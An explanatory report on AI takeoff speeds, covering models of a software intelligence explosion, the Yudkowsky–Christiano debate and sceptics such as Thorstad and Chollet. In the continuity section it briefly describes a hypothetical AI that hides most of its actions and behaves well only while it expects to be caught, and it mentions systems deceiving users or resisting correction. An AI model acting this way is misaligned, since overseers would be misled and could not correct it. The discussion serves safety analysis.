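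An earlier survey asked five AI researchers about the same scenario, and their answers implied that software progress would be about ten times faster. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it would be 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Both estimates are weak evidence, because the survey collected only five people's guesses and the model's parameters are partly guesses too. Still, an eightfold speed-up from 900 times the labour already assumes that most of the extra labour is wasted.

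This first speed-up from replacing people would be dramatic, but it is a one-off gain. It would lead to an explosion only if progress then kept accelerating as the AI workforce improved itself.

### A fizzle and an explosion

Eth and Davidson illustrate the two possibilities with AI researchers who do nothing but write papers. At the start, the hardware can run one AI, which writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AIs.

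Now suppose ideas get harder to find so quickly that each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs six papers, which two AIs write in three months. The third needs 18 papers, which four AIs write in four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second needs three, which two AIs write in a month and a half. The third needs four and a half, which four AIs write in a little over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If the pattern never broke, there would be infinitely many doublings within eight months.

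The dividing line between accelerating and slowing progress is where each doubling requires twice as many papers as the last. The added difficulty then exactly cancels the growth of the workforce, so every doubling takes two months.

### The equation behind the argument

Chan and colleagues state the same idea in a form that economists use for innovation. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the effective amount of research labour. Then the speed at which software improves is:

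dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, while a λ below 1 means that they get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = E^λ ÷ A^β

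Each time software doubles, the software growth rate that a fixed workforce can produce falls by a factor of 2^β, so it halves if β is 1. A human research staff that never grew would therefore make smaller percentage gains over time.

Suppose instead that the staff doubles once. The top of the fraction rises by a factor of 2^λ. Software can then double λ/β times before the bottom has risen by the same amount and growth is back at its old rate. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r:

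r = λ/β

r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate it from past research by people, by comparing how much the field grew with how much its software improved.

Automation closes the loop because the size of the workforce now depends on the software. If A doubles because models need half as much computation to run, the developer can run twice as many of them. Chan and colleagues therefore set E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

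dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. The proportional growth rate is then c × A^(λ−β). It rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r is greater than 1.

The result also makes sense without the algebra, because one doubling of software now supplies one doubling of labour, which is enough for r further doublings at the old growth rate. Each doubling therefore supplies more than enough labour for the next if r is 1.5, but too little if r is 0.7. In the story about papers, where λ is 1, r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and about 1.7 in the explosion.

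Setting E equal to kA is safest when software improves by needing less compute to run. But developers also use better training methods to produce more capable models, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, but call this assumption questionable. It could underestimate the effect of more capable models, since even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. It could also overestimate the effect if the models improve mainly at tasks that were never holding research back.

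### Seventeen months to tenfold speed

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues average historical estimates from three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly as long as software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency.

The difference between λ and β is 0.39. Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. In months, the first nine doublings last approximately 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. To become ten times faster, progress needs log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine gives:

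4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year of progress at the present pace would then take about five weeks.

The table compares this example with three hypothetical cases. All of them start with a doubling that takes 4.5 months.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace after nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times the starting pace |
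| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% | 25 months | 3.4 times |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1 | 100% | 41 months | Unchanged |
| 0.70 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 124% | 9 years and 3 months | One-seventh |

In the last row, λ is below β and progress slows. The second doubling takes 5.6 months, the fifth takes 10.6, and the ninth takes more than two years, even though AI does all the research throughout and the workforce ends up 512 times as large as it was at the start. Good did not allow for this possibility when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

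The first two rows have the same r, but progress takes about 32 months to become ten times faster in the second, nearly twice as long as in the first. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how sharply depends on the difference between them. An estimate of r alone is therefore not enough to tell a fast takeoff from a slower one.

This matters because the λ in Chan and colleagues' example is suspiciously high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, so researchers would help one another more than they got in one another's way. Yet the paper lists duplicated effort among the forces that slow research down. One possible explanation is that researchers' computing power was also growing rapidly, and some of the progress it produced was attributed to labour. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could make r look too high.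 The section "Do research gains outrun diminishing returns?" examines the estimates, which are very uncertain, and whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop.

The example is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that the first doubling takes as long as it does now and that replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers makes no immediate difference. An initial eightfold speed-up, as in Davidson and Houlden's median, would divide every time in the table by eight, so the nine doublings in the first row would take about two months.

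Even if AI progress slows over time, a fast start could make it hard to manage. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is only 0.7 but the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in ten months before progress slows much further. They think this is roughly comparable to the present annual growth in AI capacity from software and hardware together. But this growth would come from software alone and start from systems that could already do the work of AI researchers.

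### Ord's correction

In the first row of the table, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into 19 months. On a graph, software quality rises towards a vertical line at 19 months, called a vertical asymptote. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that physical limits rule this out, but a model that goes to infinity may also be misleading about the period just before. Ord shows that the infinity depends on an easily missed assumption.

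Ord writes the equation for automated research as dA/dt = kA^r, where r stands for 1+λ−β instead of λ/β. This report calls his exponent q and keeps r for λ/β. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but they generally differ elsewhere. In Chan and colleagues' example, both are 1.39 because β is almost exactly 1. In the table's second row, r is still 1.39 but q is only about 1.2. If q is even slightly above 1, the growth rate in Ord's equation keeps rising and A reaches infinity in a finite time.

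That happens because the equation treats self-improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain in software immediately makes the workforce a little better, with no delay for training or testing a new model. Real improvement happens in cycles, and Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time.

For example, suppose that the speed of improvement equals the square of A, and that A starts at 1. If improvement is continuous, A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the improved system goes to work only at the end of each unit of time, A has reached only 2 by then, and it grows to 6, 42 and 1,806 over the next three units. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is always finite.

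No finite number of finite steps can add up to infinity. For a vertical asymptote, there must be infinitely many circuits of the loop within a limited time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero, and quickly. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed after two years, and that AI researchers running on those computers do the work of designing the next ones. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total is:

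2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years because each generation takes half as long as the last. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on would also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite, so infinitely many generations would take forever.

Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to an infinite one. Even a gain of one unit of ability per generation is enough if the generations get shorter quickly enough. If they don't, there is no asymptote, even when each generation multiplies ability by an enormous and growing factor.

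The doubling time of software can shrink even if the time between generations doesn't. If every generation takes three months but each brings a bigger improvement than the last, software doubles more and more often. Progress accelerates, perhaps sharply, but does not become infinite in a finite time.

Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, yet the ninth doubling in their example takes about two weeks. If the AI workforce benefits from better software only once every three months, and nothing else in the example changes, software takes about 27 months to improve as much as it does in 17 months in the original example. At 19 months, when the original example reaches infinity, software is only about 25 times as good as at the start. The explosion still happens in this calculation, but it comes later and its last stage is less abrupt.

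### How short could a generation get?

The fixed three months may be too pessimistic, since developers could choose to shorten their training runs. In Eth and Davidson's example, a developer whose training became thirty times more efficient could cut training time to a third and still train a model with ten times as much effective computation. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into eight months.

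This would satisfy Ord's condition on generation times, but the developer would have to use some of each improvement for speed, leaving less for making the next system more capable. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that it might not be possible to keep r above 1 while shortening each run. In a related analysis, Davidson estimated that the need to retrain would make the transition from full automation to superhuman AI take one to three times as long.

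Some improvements don't need a long training run. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite the program that organises its work. Ord doubts that such quick improvement loops could drive an intelligence explosion by themselves, because they change only a small part of what makes a system good at research and would soon run out of useful changes. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips can take decades. AI could shorten all of these loops, but each probably has a minimum length.

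Ord therefore expects any explosion to go through several phases. Progress starts out exponential, at the speed of human research, then accelerates as AI takes over and generations get shorter. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth may settle into a new, much steeper exponential, provided that each generation still improves on the last by a constant proportion. If later generations brought proportionally larger gains, growth could keep accelerating even with a fixed generation time. Finally, progress levels off as the systems approach some limit on what they can become. So the more likely extreme is very fast growth without a vertical asymptote.

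Observers can therefore infer less from a burst of acceleration than the simple equation suggests. If an AI measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, it would never reach a vertical asymptote, though a believer in that equation might infer that one was coming. Ord thinks companies should measure their generation times, since these may reveal more about how far an acceleration can go.

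The correction offers little reassurance about a fast takeoff, which requires only that a few years' worth of progress happen within months. A constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year. Ord considers that dangerous even though the shape of the curve would not change.

### How far could it go?

The equation also puts no upper limit on how good software can become. Davidson and Houlden add one, and make r fall steadily as software approaches it. They guess that the first systems able to automate AI research could become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before reaching the limit. They base this range partly on the human brain, which seems to learn with far less computation than such systems would need.

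The limit would affect progress long before software reached it. In Chan and colleagues' example, r starts at 1.39. If the limit were a factor of 10^10 away, Davidson and Houlden's rule would bring r below 1 after about ten doublings, with more than two-thirds of the possible doublings still to go. Progress would peak at about four and a half times its starting speed, instead of exceeding ten times, and then slow down. Davidson and Houlden chose a steady fall in r largely for simplicity, and say the assumed fall could be too fast or too slow.

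Simulations under many different assumptions give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress in that time. They give about a 40% chance of three years' progress within four months. For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, to the first version of ChatGPT. A repeat of that improvement, starting from systems as good as professional AI researchers, could plausibly produce AI well beyond human experts in many fields.

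These probabilities all assume that AI has already automated AI research and that nobody slows it down. Eth and Davidson make similar assumptions and reluctantly put the probability of a software intelligence explosion between 30% and 60%. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. The argument does show that an explosion could happen without a sudden breakthrough or infinite growth, even if ideas keep getting harder to find. Whether one would happen depends on quantities that researchers have only begun to measure.

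## The case for fast but continuous change

The equations in the last section all describe smooth curves, even where the pace becomes extreme. Paul Christiano has argued that AI will develop smoothly throughout, because any system able to transform the world will come soon after one that is slightly worse. His argument is the main alternative to Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden break, though both think progress could be very fast.

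### The slightly worse version

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that it is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than to make the thing itself. If many people are trying, and the worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will make the worse version first. An AI slightly less capable than an incredibly intelligent one would bring almost as much growth and military power, so the world should already be changing dramatically by the time the incredibly intelligent one arrives.

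Investors would also push toward continuous change. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier, half that sum should have been enough to train a less capable AI that could still transform the world. Its owners would have had six months of enormous profits, so someone would probably have taken that opportunity. The argument depends on there being many developers and plenty of money, so it is weak for a technology that hardly anyone is working on.

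Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. Before any AI is great at improving AI, he argues, some AI will be mediocre at it. In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a case in which AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. Christiano argued that if some later prototype could reach superintelligence in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, so the earlier system would have got there first. But he allowed that takeoff could be very abrupt if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day started.

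Christiano called the continuous path "slow", yet he said it meant that AI would have a larger impact sooner. This makes sense if superintelligence arrives on the same date either way, because AI two years before that date would already be reshaping industries on a continuous path but would have little effect before a sudden break. Yudkowsky objected that the date isn't the same, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later as well. Their view may therefore put the large effects further from the present. Christiano favored the continuous path but, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

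### Aeroplanes and bombs

Yudkowsky agreed that every invention has precursors, but said that they often achieve little or nothing, even when the design is nearly complete. An hour before the Chicago reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a pile of uranium that could not quite sustain one. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew a fifth as fast as the one that worked. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

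The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who joined a later part of Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion, thought the Wright brothers fitted Christiano's view quite well. Their first flight made no immediate difference to the travel industry, which changed only after decades of further investment. Christiano expects smooth progress on measures that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of carrying a passenger one mile, but hardly anybody had been competing over how high a machine could fly. On this reading, AI's equivalent of the first flight has already happened, perhaps with the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012, and the long period of improvement has been under way since, whereas Yudkowsky thinks the equivalent of the first flight is still to come.

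History offers some support to each of them. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of a later round of the debate, describes an AI Impacts investigation that found ten large, well-supported discontinuities across 38 technological trends. One came with the first aeroplane able to cross the Atlantic non-stop, which was much faster than any ship. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they had the range. Another was the Paris Gun of the First World War, which fired shells about six times as high as anything people had launched before. It had little military use, so few people had much reason to care how high shells could go.

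AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain jumps, so ten in 38 is not a base rate. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this and arrived at 24%. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubted that either number mattered much. He argued that someone trying to predict the first atomic bomb should have studied nuclear physics and spent little time on steam engines. Shah answered that nuclear weapons relied on entirely new physics, which gave people a reason to expect a jump before anyone had tested a bomb. He saw nothing comparable in AI. This seems the right way to use the history. A low base rate puts the burden of proof on whoever predicts a jump, and a good account of what makes general intelligence different could meet it.

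### Evolution and the cheetah investor

Yudkowsky's best candidate for such an account is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so an easy improvement could go unmade for millions of years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales would soar once it did. AI developers are looking hard for anything that makes their systems more useful, so they should miss fewer gains of this kind.

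Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. He argued that a fairly small change to an ape's brain produced a huge range of new abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for, so such changes must exist. Developers might also overlook one. In a November conversation with Christiano, he imagined an investor who wants faster cheetahs and can copy other species. The investor would study falcons and ignore humans, because humans run slowly. General intelligence produces nothing faster than a cheetah until there is enough of it to build cars.

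But Christiano pointed out that humans are also very good at breeding animals. An investor with access to human intelligence would use it to breed better cheetahs long before anyone built a car. Likewise, engineers who make specialised robots would use an early general AI to help with their designs, even if it were useless as a robot itself. Christiano's argument is the stronger one, and events have since supported it. Companies used language models in their own engineering well before the models could do an engineer's whole job.

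Even if evolution is read as gradual, it doesn't guarantee much time for an AI transition. About seven million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* scales this down to the history of AI research, which began in the mid-1950s, and gets about one year. The essay admits that the comparison is very forced, but it shows that a transition can have many intermediate stages and still be short.

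### The search for a bet

Yudkowsky remarked that reality kept surprising people who reasoned like Christiano. Christiano became frustrated with this and offered to bet on almost anything to do with AI. They had great trouble finding a suitable question because each thought his own view fit the present world well, so both would predict the next few years by extending current trends. Yudkowsky's most distinctive predictions also concerned the end of the process, when it would be too late to collect on a bet.

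Yudkowsky and Christiano identified some events that would favour one view over the other. Yudkowsky said he would move slightly towards Christiano's view if a developer spent more than $50 billion on one model, and much further at $10 trillion. Christiano said that within a few years he would be very surprised if any single clever idea helped as much as quadrupling the computing power. He estimated that the transformer had easily exceeded that in 2017, with gains of 10 to 100 times on translation. He thought gains of that size were coming to an end, while Yudkowsky expected more of them. This was close to their central disagreement, but they never bet on it.

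Christiano also gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis would come before the world economy sustained growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before AI ended the world at between 40% and 65%, depending on how long that took. A proof made with AI arrived in November 2026, while world growth was still far below 7%. This favours Yudkowsky, who expected AI to become impressive without changing the economic figures. It favours him only slightly, because Christiano had said soon after giving his estimate that such a proof would not be very surprising, since he did not know where formal mathematics would fall among the useful things AI might learn to do.

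The one clear bet was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that he gave AI less than an 8% chance of a gold medal by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Yudkowsky won. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold.

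Christiano had written that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had also explained that the result would be a poor test of continuity, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving, it was worth little money, and there was hardly any trend to break. By his own scoring rule, the win earned Yudkowsky one bit of credit, meaning that an observer who had trusted the two equally might now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. Even that may be too much, because Epoch AI found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond any system.

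Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagreed about where the decisive advance would come from. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view depended on its coming from mainstream, profitable research, and Christiano said it more or less did. He expected the work leading to transformative AI to be much more crowded than research on language models was in 2021. They discussed EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from about two hours of play, perhaps four times as efficiently as its predecessor. Yudkowsky considered it a large leap in a little-studied area and thought the last step to powerful AI might look similar. Christiano emphasized that few people had worked on the benchmark and that efficiency on it had already been doubling or quadrupling each year.

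So far, mainstream AI development has produced the most capable systems, as Christiano expected. His forecast about the economy looks less likely to hold. A smooth rise in AI ability can still fail his output test if regulation and slow adoption delay its effects, or if the last stages arrive before the economy has had time to double over four years. Anyone who expects superintelligence within the next year or two should therefore expect a takeoff that is fast by Christiano's definition, even if no single system jumps above the trend.

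### Davidson's model

In January 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify the continuous view. His compute-centric model estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of the world's jobs, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. It counted a job as soon as AI could do it, whether or not any employer had switched to AI.

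The model ranks AI systems by effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson's main input was the gap in effective compute between the 20% system and the 100% system. Nobody had a good way to measure this gap, so he settled on a range from 10 times to a billion times, with the most weight around 10,000 times.

Two feedback loops then help AI to cross the gap. Impressive systems attract investment, which pays for bigger training runs, and capable systems take over some of the research on software and chips. Human labour and physical equipment hold these loops back. To represent this, Davidson borrowed a formula that economists use for production in which one input can only partly replace another. With two equally important inputs x and y, it is:

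output = ((x^ρ + y^ρ) ÷ 2)^(1/ρ)

Davidson set ρ (rho) at −0.5. If x and y both start at 1, so does output. Making x a hundred times larger then raises output only 3.3 times, and even an unlimited supply of x could raise it no more than fourfold. AI that can do half the work therefore helps a good deal, but the half it can't do soon limits output. As AI learns the remaining tasks, this limit weakens, and progress speeds up most towards the end.

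Effective compute grew about tenfold a year in the early part of the median run. At that rate, a 10,000-fold gap would take four years to cross, but the model's central estimate was about three because AI would be doing much of the research by then. Davidson expected AI to go from matching human professionals at practically all mental work to far surpassing them in another 1 to 12 months. Nearly all of that range counts as a fast takeoff by the definition used here, although Davidson belonged to the camp known for predicting a slow one.

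The model had 16 main inputs and about 50 lesser ones, and many were educated guesses. Changing those guesses moved its predicted dates a lot, and some of the dates now look wrong. Davidson expected investors to recognize AI's potential in about 2034 and full automation to become possible in about 2043, but the investment boom was under way within a year or two of the report. The predicted acceleration was less sensitive to the guesses, and usually disappeared only if extra researchers added very little or if bottlenecks almost completely dominated.

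Davidson's 2025 work with Daniel Eth and Tom Houlden, described in the previous section, considers only software and no longer uses the share of jobs as a measure. This avoids having to guess the gap between 20% and 100% of jobs, which strongly affected the three-year figure.

### Smooth but too steep

Continuity would help alignment researchers. If the most dangerous systems closely resemble slightly weaker ones, researchers can study the weaker ones first. Faults such as deceiving users or resisting correction might appear while they were still mild enough to survive, and developers could test remedies and apply the ones that worked to later systems. Governments would have visible evidence to act on. After a sudden jump, people would have to rely on methods they had never tried on anything similar.

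Correcting a fault takes time, and continuous progress may not leave enough of it. Suppose that a fault becomes obvious when a system reaches a tenth of the ability at which the fault would be catastrophic, and that finding the cause and training a corrected model takes six months. A tenfold rise in ability is about 3.3 doublings. If ability doubles every year, developers have 40 months, enough for six attempts. If it doubles every month, they have a little over three months, too little for even one. Progress is continuous in both cases, but whether it is manageable depends on how the time between warning and danger compares with the time needed for a correction. In Davidson's last stage, which lasts 1 to 12 months, developers could make at most two such attempts.

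Steady growth can also look abrupt to the people living through it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, at a time when nobody can measure it properly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, the only visible result is a minor paper about better benchmark scores, which would not alarm a government. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, the growth rate is the same, but society is transformed and a government would be alarmed.

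The system's behaviour might change suddenly too. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed an AI that wants to act against its operators and can hide 95% of what it does. It would expect to be caught, so it would behave well. A slightly more capable successor that could hide everything would not have that reason to wait. Researchers who studied the weaker system would see good behaviour and might draw the wrong lesson from it. "Which alignment failures depend on a fast takeoff?" discusses the separate question of whether developers correct the failures they can see.

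People may also waste the time they get. Christiano expected that everyone would probably be "freaking out" before the most powerful systems arrived, but Yudkowsky pointed to Covid-19, when rich countries lost interest in building more vaccine factories once they had secured most of their own doses. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well but is not safer in every respect. A project that threatened a sudden leap might frighten people into stopping it, but a series of small steps gives nobody an obvious moment to object. Researchers may approve each new system mainly because the last one caused no disaster.

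## The case against an explosion

Most informed sceptics now accept that AI will keep improving and will do more of the work of improving itself, but they doubt that this will lead to a long period of accelerating growth. Some expect further improvements to become too hard too quickly. Others argue that even a very capable AI would depend on people, companies and equipment that would not speed up with it.

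### How much growth an explosion needs

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most systematic version of the case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He accepts that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that self-improving machines would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

He finds that this claim rests on growth assumptions its defenders rarely justify. I. J. Good assumed that general intelligence is a single quantity that machines can have, and that it would grow faster and faster once machines designed machines. Even exponential growth may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years if intelligence doubles every two years. Most authors therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth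 rate itself keeps rising. In Nick Bostrom's version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

Many quantities grow like this for a while and then level off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 paper fitted a hyperbola to the trend and projected that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population on that date was a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion.

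The comparison is evidence against infinite growth, but growth can be large before it levels off. Davidson and Houlden include a ceiling on software in their simulations, and still estimate that automated research would more likely than not fit three years of AI progress into one. That is much less growth than the hypothesis Thorstad criticizes requires, yet it could be enough for a fast and dangerous takeoff. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His argument is therefore much stronger against godlike machines than against a few years of progress arriving in a few months.

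### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. Drug discovery, farming and chipmaking have all needed more and more research for each advance. He argues that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself, whoever works on it. Over many rounds of self-improvement, even a slow decline in research productivity would add up.

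The argument from automated research already allows for this. Thorstad needs ideas to get harder faster than the AI workforce grows, and a general tendency for ideas to get harder doesn't show that. "Do research gains outrun diminishing returns?" compares attempts to measure the balance, including a sceptical one by the futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*

Bottlenecks are a separate problem. Suppose that AI can speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of the time in some process, but can't speed up the rest. If those steps become s times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

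1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/s)

If steps that take up 90% of a process's time run ten times faster, the whole process runs 5.3 times faster. Running those steps a hundred times faster raises the overall speedup to 9.2, and no improvement to them can raise it above 10. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Thorstad applies it to the whole loop of self-improvement, which also depends on mining, energy and factories, and concludes that a single bottleneck could halt an explosion.

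"Halt" is too strong if the objection rests on this arithmetic alone. A bottleneck of this kind limits the process to ten times its old speed but doesn't stop it, so a developer could still make a decade of progress in a year. The objection is stronger if the slow steps make up a larger share of the work. If they take half the time, AI can at most double the pace.

Physical limits also apply more strongly to some versions of the case for an explosion than to others. Thorstad's example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Some transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more densely creates heat that is hard to remove, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. These limits give good reason to doubt that hardware could improve explosively. But a software intelligence explosion would run on developers'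 existing chips, so the limits would slow later progress more than the explosion itself.

Thorstad's last reason for doubt is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be odd to call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

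Whether the gains look linear depends partly on the scale. Every 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad also asked defenders of the explosion to name a plausible measure that had grown exponentially, and said that nobody had named one. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete has been doubling every few months and is now a fair candidate.

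This part of Thorstad's case has held up worst, although METR's trend doesn't entirely refute it. Task length isn't the same as general intelligence, and it grew while developers were spending exponentially more on computing. The trend doesn't show how quickly AI would improve if its own labour were the only input increasing.

### Chalmers, Bostrom and the "core hope"

Thorstad thinks extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, so he also examines the evidence two philosophers have offered. David Chalmers argued in 2010 that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer should then be able to design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself. At that rate, intelligence would grow a thousandfold in 73 generations.

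The result depends heavily on the gains not shrinking. If each generation's percentage gain is nine-tenths of the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), intelligence never reaches three times its starting level. As evidence against shrinking gains, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person, suggesting that a small advantage in design ability made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

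Thorstad has two good replies. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his example is weak evidence about the fiftieth generation. Using him as an example also confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of his contemporaries may well have been more intelligent, but they didn't design computers.

Bostrom offered more detail. Thorstad finds some of his suggestions plausible but thinks they don't lead very far. For instance, an AI could learn a great deal by absorbing the Library of Congress, but humanity already has it. Language models have since proved Thorstad right about this example.

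Thorstad argues that two of Bostrom's other suggestions, a single missing insight and a point at which general reasoning overtakes specialised tricks, merely restate the "core hope" of an explosion. Either would produce an explosion if it happened, but Bostrom gave no evidence that either was likely. This criticism of Bostrom's text is fair, but it applies less to Steven Byrnes, who has since offered evidence from the brain for a missing insight.

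Thorstad's final complaint concerns Bostrom's historical assumption that computer systems had been doubling in capability every 18 months on roughly constant effort. If so, each doubling had halved the difficulty of further improvement, and Bostrom's formula then gives hyperbolic growth once the system does the work of improving itself.

But research effort had not been constant. Thorstad cites an estimate that keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. This correction matters less than he suggests. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity rose about three-million-fold over the same period, so the effort needed for each additional unit of capacity still fell enormously. Bostrom's formula would still give faster-than-exponential growth if the ability to do research rose in step with chip capacity. Thorstad's conclusion therefore rests mainly on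 his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware capacity.

The wording of that conclusion has softened. The 2022 paper called the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended very low confidence in the hypothesis. The journal version, Thorstad (2024), calls them "undersupported" and recommends low confidence. An undersupported assumption may still be true, and the later wording fits the arguments better.

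### Does intelligence belong to individuals?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming tool Keras, argues in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that a brain is only one part of what makes someone intelligent. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities. A clever person ten thousand years ago had no writing and few hard problems to learn from, and so could achieve little by modern standards. Chollet compares improving a brain without changing its surroundings to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

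He also appealed to a mathematical result called the "no free lunch" theorem. Averaged over every possible problem, no problem-solving method does better than chance, so an intelligent system must be specialised for certain problems. Yudkowsky wrote MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which answers with the example of predicting coin flips. One simple rule puts the chance of heads at:

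(heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, this gives about 67%. The rule is useless if every sequence of flips is equally likely, but it soon adapts to any coin with a fixed bias. A person can also notice patterns that the rule misses, such as strict alternation. Some methods are therefore much more general than others in a world with patterns. The theorem does not limit how general a machine could be in our world.

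Chollet's most intuitive argument is that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky answers that all human brains are much alike. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, so we can't infer from his career what such a brain could do. The cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket would have been an equally poor guide to what humans could do.

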